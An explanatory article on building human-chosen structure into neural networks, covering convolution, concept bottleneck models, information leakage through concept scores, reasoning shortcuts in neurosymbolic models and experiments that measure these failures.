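# Building human-chosen structure into AI models, and what happens when the structure is wrong

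## What it means to build structure into a model

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. People choose how the operations connect before training, but in most large networks they decide little else, and what each internal part computes is a by-product of training. Some designers also force every prediction through a short list of named properties, divide the network into parts with intended jobs, or control which training data can change which weights. Each of these is a structural prior, a constraint on a model's organisation that people choose before or during training rather than one the model learns from the data. Designers usually add such constraints so that people can understand the model's internal computations. For example, a radiologist could check and correct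 a number labelled "bone spur" inside an X-ray model, but this works only if the number actually represents bone spurs.

### A constraint that holds by arithmetic

Convolution, the operation that gives convolutional neural networks their name, is a structural prior with no human label attached, and its guarantee is exact. Take a layer that reads a row of pixel values x and outputs the row Wx, where W is a table of weights. In an ordinary "fully connected" layer every entry of W is free. Now require that a shifted input always give the same output, shifted by the same amount (the technical name is shift equivariance). The textbook section *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* derives the consequence with a single bright pixel. Put the pixel at position k, and the layer outputs column k of W. Move it to position k+1, and the layer outputs column k+1. The requirement makes the second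 column a copy of the first, moved down one row:

W(i+1, k+1) = W(i, k) for every i and k.

The same weight therefore repeats along each diagonal of the weight matrix. Convolution usually adds locality as well, which sets every weight to zero except those linking nearby positions. Weiler explains in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* that sharing weights makes a layer's output shift along with its input, and that requiring this behaviour in turn forces the weights to be shared. The behaviour also holds across several layers. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) notes that shifting an image before passing it through a stack of such layers gives the same result as shifting the output afterwards, apart from effects at the edges.

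Convolution can greatly reduce the number of weights a model needs. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Networks* gives the example of an edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour from it, on an image of 320 by 280 pixels. A convolution needs two weights to do this, while a full table of weights needs more than eight billion entries, nearly all of them zero. The chapter calls convolution an "infinitely strong prior". A prior is a belief about which weights are plausible before any data arrive. A weak prior lets the data move the weights more or less freely, a strong one has more influence on where they end up, and an infinitely strong one forbids certain values whatever the data show, so the data cannot correct it if it is false. For example, if every photograph shows a face cropped to the same frame, the top of the picture needs an eyebrow detector and the bottom needs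 a chin detector, but a layer with shared weights has to run both everywhere.

Anyone can verify the shift guarantee from the wiring alone. But the wiring does not determine what any detector responds to, so no detector is guaranteed to respond to eyebrows.

### Structure with a human label

Suppose instead that a designer sets aside one number in the network for "black wings". The wiring can guarantee that the final answer depends on this number, but not that the number goes up when the bird has black wings and for no other reason. Training examples push the number toward that behavior, but they may not be enough to ensure it.

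Three families of methods build human-chosen structure into a model and risk that structure being wrong. One uses a concept layer, in which each designated number or direction is labelled with a concept, a property that a person can recognise and name.

Modular networks attach the intended meaning to larger parts. Their commonest form in language models is the mixture of experts, a layer that contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token (a word or a fragment of one). The router computes a score for every expert from the token's current vector x, keeps the highest few, and turns the scores into weights p. The layer then outputs

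Σ pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey, count this as a route to transparency because the path of each input is explicit and traceable. The path records which experts ran, though, and that is a different matter from what they are for. In the basic design the router learns its choices along with everything else, and no expert comes with a job description.

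The last family of methods changes the training process. Gradient routing, for example, lets chosen data update only chosen parts of the network, in the hope that what the model learns from that data will stay in those parts.

### The concept bottleneck model

Concept layers have the longest experimental record of the three, and most of it descends from one design. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took up an older idea from face and animal recognition and gave it a simple general form. A concept encoder g maps the input x to k numbers, one per concept. A label predictor f maps those numbers to the answer:

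ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)).

The hats mark predictions; c and y are the true concept values and the true answer, and the training data must supply both. Since f receives only ĉ, everything the model uses from the input must pass through the bottleneck of those k numbers. This design assumes that, given the concepts, the input holds no further information about the answer. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption formally and surveys more than 100 papers on such models, 50 of them from 2025 compared with two from 2020.

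Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. The first used 36,369 observations of knees from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients with or at risk of the disease. The model graded severity on a four-level scale from ten clinical concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space. The second used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Crowdworkers' annotations of individual photographs were noisy, so the experimenters took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. Training therefore pushes the encoder to predict black wings even for a crow whose wings are out of sight, which it can do only by using some other part of the picture.

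The two halves can learn in three ways:

- Independent training fits g to the true concepts and, separately, fits f to predict y from the true concepts c. The label predictor meets the encoder's imperfect guesses only at test time.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to predict y from the encoder's outputs g(x).
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising task loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ · concept loss(g(x), c).

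The number λ controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the concept labels. As λ falls towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows, the result approaches sequential training. Joint training also adjusts the encoder to reduce errors in the final answer, so a concept's number can drift from its label when that improves the answer.

| Model | Knee grade: root mean square error (scale 0–3) | Bird species: share wrong |
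|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the data. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between two and seven percentage points, and the loss was smallest for the version with the most freedom to adjust its concepts. The encoders predicted their concepts well, with an average error of about 3% on the bird attributes. A simple linear classifier used to read the same attributes from the standard network after training had an error of about 9%.

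The bottleneck also helped when Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 63% of the birds wrong, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. The researchers caution that an arbitrary list of concepts would not necessarily bring the same benefit.

Intervention sets the design apart. A person can set a concept to a chosen value and observe how the output changes. Suppose the encoder is given a photograph of a black-billed cuckoo in poor light and outputs 0.3 for "black bill", 0.7 for "yellow bill", 0.9 for "brown back" and 0.9 for "white belly". Suppose also that the label predictor adds the back and belly values to three times the value of the matching bill colour. The black-billed cuckoo scores 3 × 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, and the yellow-billed cuckoo scores 3 × 0.7 + 0.9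 + 0.9 = 3.9. If these are the only candidates, the usual conversion to probabilities gives the wrong species 77%. A birdwatcher looks at the picture and corrects the bill, setting black to 1 and yellow to 0. The scores become 4.8 and 1.8, and the model now gives the black-billed cuckoo 95%, without any retraining. The edit changes a number in the model and has no bearing on what causes what in nature, a distinction Koh and colleagues draw.

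They simulated these corrections by copying true concept values from the dataset, without involving radiologists or birdwatchers. Correcting just two concepts reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they corrected whole groups of concepts, such as wing colour, in random order, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. A model is intervenable if it improves as people supply more correct concept values. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats intervenability as a separate test from accuracy on the answer and accuracy on the concepts.

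Models with similar accuracy can differ in how much they benefit from corrections. Independent training gave the best knee results when all ten concepts were correct, but slightly worse results than other training methods when no corrections were made. This makes sense because its label predictor had learned from true concept values. Replacing the small non-linear label predictor with a linear one left accuracy about the same but made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

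### Two ways for an explanation to be right

If the number called "black bill" in the cuckoo example actually responded to the red ring around the bird's eye, the arithmetic of the correction would be the same. Someone who knew the label predictor could still forecast exactly how the answer changes when the number changes, but they would be wrong about what the number measures.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the Guide Labs report on its language model Steerling-8B, defines an explanation as causally faithful if it correctly predicts how the output changes when the part of the model it names is changed. The definition has three conditions. The part must belong to the computation that produces the output. The predicted change in the output's score must match the observed change to within a stated tolerance, |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ. And the edit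 must be of a kind that training has prepared the model for, since a model's response to values that never occurred in training is unreliable.

Semantic faithfulness requires that the human label correctly describe what the part encodes, and that the named parts together account for at least a stated share of the prediction, with the remainder reported. Guide Labs gives the example of a part labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Turning the part down changes the output just as the explanation predicted, but the label is still incomplete, a failure known as leakage.

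For a concept layer whose contributions simply add up, the tolerance ξ can be zero. The architecture guarantees this, much as convolution guarantees its shift behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that each value matches the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues trained one of the knee models jointly with λ at only 0.01, so the answer counted for far more than the concepts. Giving this model the true concept values made its grades slightly worse, because its label predictor had adapted to values that no longer lined up with the clinical concepts they were named after.

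### Should people supply the structure at all?

The case for designing interpretability into a model starts with an argument in Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't match it everywhere, because an explanation that did would make the original model unnecessary. If the explanation is right 90% of the time, users don't know which 10% to distrust. Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. In data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that draws on more than 130 factors. The argument is strongest for tabular data with meaningful columns, as in this example. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build. Madsen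 and colleagues extend the case to language models. They argue that ordinary training doesn't require a model to have parts that people can understand, so tools that look for such parts afterwards may find information that is present but unused. They propose adding that requirement to training.

Others would let structure emerge and study it afterwards. The best-known argument for leaving human knowledge out is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built in what they knew, and this helped for a while before general methods using far more computation overtook them. Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think" eventually fails. The essay is about capability and does not discuss whether people can interpret the resulting models. Still, its argument can be combined with tools for examining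 trained networks to form a coherent programme of training without constraints and then finding out what the network learned, including features people had no name for. Gao and colleagues accept that direct experiments on a trained model's components give fairly faithful local findings, but they consider these too fine-grained to add up to an account of the whole model. The 9% error in reading bird attributes out of a standard network is also a modest point against the programme, at least for anyone who needs those particular attributes.

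A middle view is that people should supply only weak constraints. In the version Gao and colleagues describe, a training penalty favours having few active connections, and separate sub-circuits form without anyone specifying their boundaries. Rudin's spectrum of interpretable models likewise includes lightly constrained ones, such as a model whose output may only rise as a certain input rises. A penalty is weak in the sense that enough data can override it. Data cannot override convolution, but convolution is weak in another sense, because it assumes very little about the content of images. That may be why modern vision networks still use it, as even Sutton observes, though he lists symmetries among the things not to build in. With weak constraints, somebody still has to work out what the resulting parts do, and too strong a sparsity penalty can make training harder or the model less capable.

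Much of this disagreement depends on facts about trained models: whether the named parts keep their intended meaning, whether the information behind an answer bypasses them, and what happens when the structure is wrong. The structure can be wrong because the list of concepts omits something that matters, or because the data lack the regularity that the wiring imposes, as with the cropped faces.

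## Theory: why a named part can hold more than its name says

Koh and colleagues' encoders predicted bird attributes with an average error of about 3%. This error measures only whether each concept's score falls on the right side of a cut-off. The score itself can carry much more information, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose a model has one concept, "black wings", and has to tell species A from species B. The species are equally common and half the birds in each have black wings, so the concept is no help in telling them apart. The concept encoder outputs these scores:

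| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Black wings present | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Black wings absent | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If any score above 0.5 counts as "present", the encoder classifies every bird's wings correctly. A label predictor that received only the true concept could do no better than chance. But each score occurs in only one species, so a label predictor that receives the score can identify the species every time. Even a crude one that outputs "B" whenever the score exceeds 0.25 is correct for three birds in four.

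Information theory puts a number on the surplus. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, and H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z. The difference between them is the mutual information, I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). Let Y be the species, C the true concept and Z the score. Then

I(C;Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and I(Z;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The score carries one full bit about an answer on which the concept carries none. That bit is leakage.

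Training on concept labels favours more confident scores than 0.6 and 0.4, but this may not remove the leaked bit. If black-winged birds score 0.98 or 0.99 depending on their species, and the others 0.01 or 0.02, the concept loss is tiny and the mutual information is still one bit. The label predictor needs larger weights to use such a narrow gap, and mutual information doesn't measure that difficulty. The example shows that perfect concept accuracy is compatible with a complete leak, but experiments are needed to measure how often training produces one.

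### Sufficient but not minimal

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss falls as a concept C becomes easier to recover from Z, the part assigned to it, so minimising the loss amounts to maximising I(Z;C). A representation is sufficient for C if it keeps everything about C, and it is also minimal if it keeps nothing else. The usual objective has no term that favours minimality, so in the worst case Z could hold a complete copy of the input X without raising the concept loss.

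The missing condition is

I(Z;X|C) = 0.

This means that someone who already knows the true concept value learns nothing more about the input from Z. Equivalently, the input affects Z only through C, so two photographs with the same concept value give the same distribution of Z. In the black-wings example, I(Z;X|C) is one bit because the score still takes one of two equally likely values among birds with the same wings.

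This standard is strict because an ordinary encoder gives one fixed output per image, so I(Z;X|C) equals H(Z|C), which is zero only if every black-winged bird gets the same score. An encoder that scores a black wing at 0.7 in poor light and 0.95 in good light fails the test, because its output reveals something about the light. A nonzero value therefore doesn't show that the extra information affects the answer. Almudévar and colleagues separate the factors outside the concept list that help predict the answer from those that don't. When the list is incomplete, keeping the helpful factors in Z lowers the loss on the answer.

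Their remedy is an extra penalty, D(p(z|x) ‖ q(z|c)), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is small only when the concept value alone predicts Z well. With the normal distributions they use, it reduces to the squared distance between the encoder's output and a target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the example, the penalty would pull the two "present" scores towards one value and the two "absent" scores towards another. If it were fully enforced, it would also cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%, since the wings alone don't distinguish the species. A real bottleneck loses some accuracy in this way whenever the concept list omits something that matters for the answer.

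Leakage also makes it unclear what value z should take when a person corrects a concept. If Z depended only on C, the value could be taken from a definite distribution p(z|c), but an ordinary concept bottleneck model has no such distribution. These models usually pass z through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and treat the result as the concept's probability. Inverting the sigmoid at exactly 1 or 0 gives plus or minus infinity, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th and 5th percentiles of the values that the encoder had produced.

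In the example, those percentiles are scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose a birdwatcher confirms whether each bird has black wings. All the black-winged birds get 0.9, so the model assigns them to species B, and all the others get 0.1, so it assigns them to species A. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although every concept was right to begin with and the birdwatcher supplied only true information.

### Meaningless concepts that still give right answers

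The "black wings" score matched its label but held more information than the label described. A model can also perform well when its labels mean nothing. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied models built by freezing a trained network and inserting a concept layer before a new final classifier. The concept layer turns the network's d activations into K concept scores, and the classifier learns to predict the answer from them. The researchers asked what happens when the K "concepts" are random mixtures of activations.

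Suppose two underlying numbers, s and t, determine all the activations, and two random concepts are 2s + t and s − t. Neither concept measures anything a person would name. But they add up to 3s, so a label predictor can recover s, then t, then every activation, and can therefore make the same predictions as the original classifier.

The general derivation rests on three assumptions:

- The activations a lie in a flat m-dimensional subspace. That is, a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed d × m matrix with perpendicular columns of length one.
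- The original classifier is linear up to the final conversion to probabilities, so g(a) = softmax(Wa).
- The concept scores are c = σ(Pa), where P is a K × d matrix of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, σ is a reversible function such as tanh, and K is at least m.

Undoing σ gives σ⁻¹(c) = Pa = (PU)z. The matrix PU has K rows and m columns, and with probability 1 its columns are linearly independent, so its pseudoinverse (PU)† recovers z exactly. The label predictor

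h(c) = softmax(W U (PU)† σ⁻¹(c)) = softmax(Wa) = g(a)

then reproduces the original classifier on every input. If the concept layer has no σ, the product W U (PU)† is a single matrix, and a linear label predictor is enough.

Real activations are unlikely to lie in a perfectly flat subspace. For a curved surface of dimension m, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a known theorem that enough random mixtures approximately preserve the distances between points. The number needed grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d, and it is larger for more sharply curved surfaces. Recovering the activations may then require a non-linear label predictor. This version also assumes that activations lie close to such a surface, a hypothesis whose evidence is empirical.

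They tested random concept layers on bird photographs, on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. With these layers, they trained only a linear label predictor. As the number of random concepts rose, accuracy approached that of the network with no bottleneck, and the error in reconstructing the activations fell. Concept layers with real names, trained on annotated images or on labels from models that match pictures with text, did only marginally better than random layers of the same size.

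High accuracy on the answer is therefore poor evidence that a concept layer means anything. The result doesn't imply that the named layers were meaningless, since a direct check against concept labels would expose a random direction. The exact derivation also doesn't cover a concept list shorter than m, and the knee model's ten clinical concepts might be too few to rebuild its activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that a wrong label and a leak can each occur without the other.

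### Right rules, right answers, wrong concepts

Concept labels are expensive, so some designers supply rules instead. In a neurosymbolic model, a neural network extracts concepts from the input, and a fixed set of logical rules derives the answer from those concepts. Training usually compares only the final answer with the data. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that correct rules and correct answers don't guarantee correct concepts. They define a reasoning shortcut as a concept encoder that fits the training answers as well as any encoder can but extracts concepts that differ from the true ones.

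Their main example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". If its encoder labels every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should. But if the same encoder is used in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians during one.

A smaller case allows a complete count. Each image shows two binary digits, and the answer is their exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the encoder reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. It reports 00 as 11 and 01 as 10, and the answer never changes:

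(1 − g₁) ⊕ (1 − g₂) = g₁ ⊕ g₂.

More data can't help, because the encoder already gives the right answer on all four possible pairs while misreading every digit.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a tutorial, counts the maps from true digits to reported digits that fit the training data. If β is the rule, a map α fits when β(α(g)) = β(g) for every pair g in the training set. The pairs 00 and 11 both give 0, so the encoder can report either pair as 00 or 11, which allows 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The pairs 01 and 10 also allow 4, so 4 × 4 = 16 maps fit, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. With three digits, four combinations give each answer, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps fit. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, meaning exchanges of concepts that leave every rule satisfied.

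These counts are not probabilities, because training doesn't pick a map at random. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* stresses that loose rules make shortcuts possible but not inevitable. Shortcuts are still very common in some small tasks. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic model on the three-digit XOR task until they had 30 well-fitted models of each kind, and every model had learned a shortcut. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% learned one. The training data for both tasks covered every combination.

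They also tested a model on real driving scenes with 21 concepts, scoring it with F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false detections. Trained only on the correct driving decisions, the model scored 71 out of 100 on decisions and 39 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to about 61 and lowered the decision score to 68. An encoder trained only on the concept labels also reached about 60, so adding the labels brought the model's concept score close to the best this network could achieve.

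Some conditions rule shortcuts out. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives a theorem for unlimited data. It assumes that the input determines the true concepts, that the rules give exactly one answer for each combination of concepts, and that a model can't gain by hedging between combinations that lead to different answers. If the count of shortcuts is also zero, any encoder that fits the answers perfectly must have the right concepts.

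The two-digit task shows what it takes to bring the count to zero:

- Restricting the encoder to read each digit separately removes 14 of the 15 shortcuts, and only the double flip survives.
- One image of 00 with its digits labelled then removes the double flip, which would report 11.
- A second task can do the same work as the label. If the model must also say whether both digits are 1, the double flip gives the wrong answer for 00.
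- Requiring that the concepts suffice to reconstruct the image stops the encoder from merging 00 with 11. But it leaves the double flip in place, because a flip loses no information.

With three digits, reading each one separately with the same function is enough to rule out shortcuts, because swapping 0 and 1 would turn 000 into 111 and change the answer from 0 to 1. When Marconato and colleagues imposed this restriction, the share of models with shortcuts dropped to zero on both the XOR task and the addition task. The restriction was not enough when they trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of handwritten digits. Dozens of shortcuts fitted that data, and no single additional remedy worked reliably. Marconato and Teso (2023) had already discussed the limits of reconstruction and concept labels as remedies in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*.

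A concept bottleneck model trained with accurate labels for every concept on every image is largely safe from swaps of this kind, since a swapped concept would contradict its labels. Marconato and colleagues expect the problem to return when labels are scarce. Full labels don't prevent leakage, though. The black-wings encoder leaked even though it matched every label it was given.

### A computer inside the simulation

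The XOR task is small enough for someone to list every misreading. The online essay *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* discusses a supplied structure flexible enough to hold almost anything. The essay starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every possible computer program and keeps those that match the observations so far. A program found this way may predict well and still be unreadable.

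To get something readable, a designer might write the laws of change in advance, as a quantum chemistry simulation. The search would then choose only the starting state of the simulated world and the "bridging laws" that translate the simulated state into predicted observations. Since the designer wrote the simulation, they should be able to inspect the state and find, say, the diamonds in it.

But nothing requires the simulated atoms to stand for real atoms. A chemistry simulation can imitate any computer, up to the limits of its memory. The search could therefore settle on a starting state in which the atoms form a computer that runs a different model of the world, with bridging laws that read the predictions off its output. A designer who looked for diamonds in that state would find computer parts. The simulated computer might well predict better than the intended solution, because the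 supplied simulation uses approximations and leaves out gravity, and the computer's program could avoid both limitations.

The author allows that extra constraints might block this particular trick, and is "pretty sure" that people can find ways to learn structures with intended meanings. The essay still predicts that other unintended solutions would remain, because the starting states that use the simulation as intended seem few compared with those that don't. That is a guess, unsupported by a count like the one for XOR or an estimate of which solutions a real search would reach. The thought experiment shows that fixing how a state changes over time doesn't fix what the state represents, but it can't support the essay's more general lesson that an optimizer "will by default abuse this structure".

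The essay also gives a practical example from the 1997 paper that introduced long short-term memory, a network design with cells meant to store information over time. The paper warned that early in training the network tends to use those cells as constant offsets. The essay's counterexample is convolution, which cannot express a solution that ignores the intended symmetry. The author suggests that a structure may have to be that restrictive before training uses it as intended.

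A reader replied in a comment under the essay that restriction isn't the only option. Human concepts may correspond to components of a world model, and there are many ways to divide a model into components. A concept such as "strawberry" should survive a change of theory, such as the model learning quantum field theory. One could therefore look for information shared by many different programs that fit the observations, and expect to find the strawberry there. The commenter concedes that this "doesn't get us all the way there". If it worked, though, even a model that ran on a computer hidden in the starting state might contain a strawberry that people could find, as long as its program shared that information with other good predictors. The designer would then identify the concept after the search instead of building it in beforehand.

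## Experiments that look for hidden information in concept layers

The "black wings" encoder was a made-up example. A simple way to test a trained concept layer for hidden information is to choose concepts that can't determine the answer and check whether the model still predicts it accurately.

### Answers that the concepts should not reveal

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They built bottleneck models with one concept each and compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted the severity grade from that concept's true value. If a score contains no information beyond its concept, the bottleneck model should not beat the oracle.

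| Source of the prediction | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (true concept values) | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The jointly trained model did almost as well with one concept as with all ten, so the bottleneck hardly restricted it. Margeloiu and colleagues judged the sequential and independent models to be about level with the oracle, and suggested that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended. Yet the sequential models beat the oracle by up to 0.09 on nine of the ten concepts and tied on the tenth. Joint training can't explain that, because a sequential encoder learns its concepts without access to the grade. Some of the margin may be harmless, because if the human readings of the X-rays contain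 errors, an encoder's graded score could track the condition of the knee better than the recorded label does.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found a clearer leak under sequential training. Their model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. A predictor given the true concepts could therefore do no better than chance, or 50%. A label predictor trained on the encoder's scores was right on 69% of test images.

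The scores help because they reflect how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the scores can differ even among images that the model confidently labels "not 4". The "4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most, and position along that direction was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues call this an extreme case because the concept labels never varied. It shows that concept scores can leak information even when they aren't trained on the final task, but the 69% doesn't indicate how large leaks are in ordinary models.

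Joint training produced a larger leak in their artificial data. Three independent numbers, x, y and z, were each positive half the time, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were positive. The bottleneck had concepts for the signs of x and y only. Someone who knows both signs can settle the answer when they match, which happens half the time, and has to guess otherwise, so the best possible accuracy is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores also partly predicted the sign of z, with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 means no information.)

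How much information leaks also depends on design details unrelated to the concepts. In another artificial task, the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy and a sequential bottleneck gave 95.9%. When Mahinpei and colleagues passed the concept scores through a sigmoid, accuracy fell to 89.5%. They warn against treating a score's usefulness to the model as a fact about the world, since a model may rely heavily on its "increased tremors" score to diagnose Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease are not strongly related in the data.

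In these tests, accuracy rises above what the true concepts allow, which shows that the extra information changes the model's answers. The tests don't identify what that information is about, and they need a task in which the true concepts leave plenty of room for improvement.

### Where concept encoders look

Another way to check a label is to find which pixels drive its score. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how much each pixel influences a chosen output. Their main method, integrated gradients, gradually turns a baseline image (here, random noise) into the photograph and adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel along the way. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, whether training was joint or independent. For "leg colour", none of the three saliency methods they tried picked out the legs.

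The saliency maps are weak evidence by themselves. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, so a diffuse map could reflect the method as well as the model. The bird labels also encourage this behaviour because they are the same for every bird of a species, so an encoder that recognises the species from the head can get the wing label right.

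Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed the images and recorded what happened to the scores. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines it, and they ask whether the score stays put when everything else changes. They tested this in several ways:

- An adversarial search looks for the changes outside the region that move the score as far as possible, even if the resulting image looks like nothing in the data.
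- A comparison of real images finds pairs that share the concept's true value but differ elsewhere, and records the largest gap between their scores.
- Masking blacks out the region of an unrelated concept and compares the effect with blacking out the concept's own region.

The first experiments used artificial pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so the shape in one position gave no clue to the shape in another. Convolutional encoders with three to seven layers all learned the concepts perfectly. The adversarial search still moved their scores by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 for the seven-layer encoders. Masking an unrelated object by blacking it out moved a seven-layer encoder's scores by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.50 for masking the object the concept describes. The encoder therefore relied mainly on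 the correct object, and the adversarial figure measures its response to patterns that never occur in the data.

On photographs, masking also gave a poor result. For the birds, blacking out the relevant body part moved the concept score by 0.113, and blacking out an unrelated part moved it by 0.107. In one example, the model predicted the same tail colour after the tail was removed. The gap was wider on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with concepts such as "bowl" and "spoon", where the relevant part moved the score by 0.144 and an unrelated part by 0.095. More varied training data helped in the comparison of real images. Scores varied less between images with the same true concept value as the researchers increased the share of concept combinations included in training from a quarter to all.

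Raman and colleagues treat locality and leakage as separate problems. An encoder that infers tail colour from the head, and always outputs exactly 1 or 0, uses the wrong part of the image but leaks nothing if its outputs are correct. Another encoder could use only the wings and still leak, if its "black wings" score also varied with a feather pattern found in only one species. An encoder that fails on locality is likely to make mistakes on unusual birds, such as one with a familiar head and an unfamiliar tail.

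### Putting a number on leakage

To measure leakage in any labelled model, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use the quantity

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C),

where Y is the answer, C the true concepts and Ĉ the predicted ones. It is the uncertainty about the answer that the predicted concepts remove for someone who already knows the true concepts. For the black-wings encoder, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Nobody can read these entropies off a real dataset, so Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts and one from the true and predicted concepts together. The difference between their average losses is the estimate.

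They tested the estimator on artificial data with the leak set to 30 different levels, using up to 10,000 examples and 200 concepts. The estimates fell along with the true leak in nearly every configuration. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the steadiest results. A few estimates were below zero, which is impossible for the true quantity, and all of these came from the smallest setting they tested. The "predicted" concepts in this test came from a formula, not a trained encoder, although the measure also behaved as expected in a preliminary test on jointly trained models. An estimate can be too low if the second classifier misses a pattern that a model's own label predictor has learned to use.

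Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use two scores from earlier leakage research. Concept-task leakage compares how much each predicted concept and its true counterpart reveal about the answer:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)).

It is zero if the predicted concept has no surplus and 1 for the black-wings encoder. Inter-concept leakage is the same kind of comparison for pairs of concepts, used to find scores that share more information with each other than the true concepts do.

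Concept-task leakage can give a different result from Makonnen and colleagues' measure, I(Y;Ĉ|C). Suppose four equally common species differ in whether their wings are black and whether their bills are black. If the "black wings" score tracks the bill instead, it carries one bit about the species, as much as the true wing concept does, so concept-task leakage is zero while I(Y;Ĉ|C) is one bit. Checking concept accuracy would reveal this complete swap, but a partial swap could be harder to notice. Concept-task leakage is also computed for one concept at a time, so it misses information that only a combination of scores reveals.

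Almudévar and colleagues leave some known attributes out of the concept list, then measure what share of the uncertainty about each one the concept layer removes beyond what the listed concepts explain. On pictures of a robot arm holding an object, where the task was to name the object's shape, an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed 28% of the uncertainty about an unlisted, task-relevant factor, compared with 35% for a network with no concept labels. On the bird photographs, both figures were 3.8%, probably because the listed attributes of a bird reveal most of the others.

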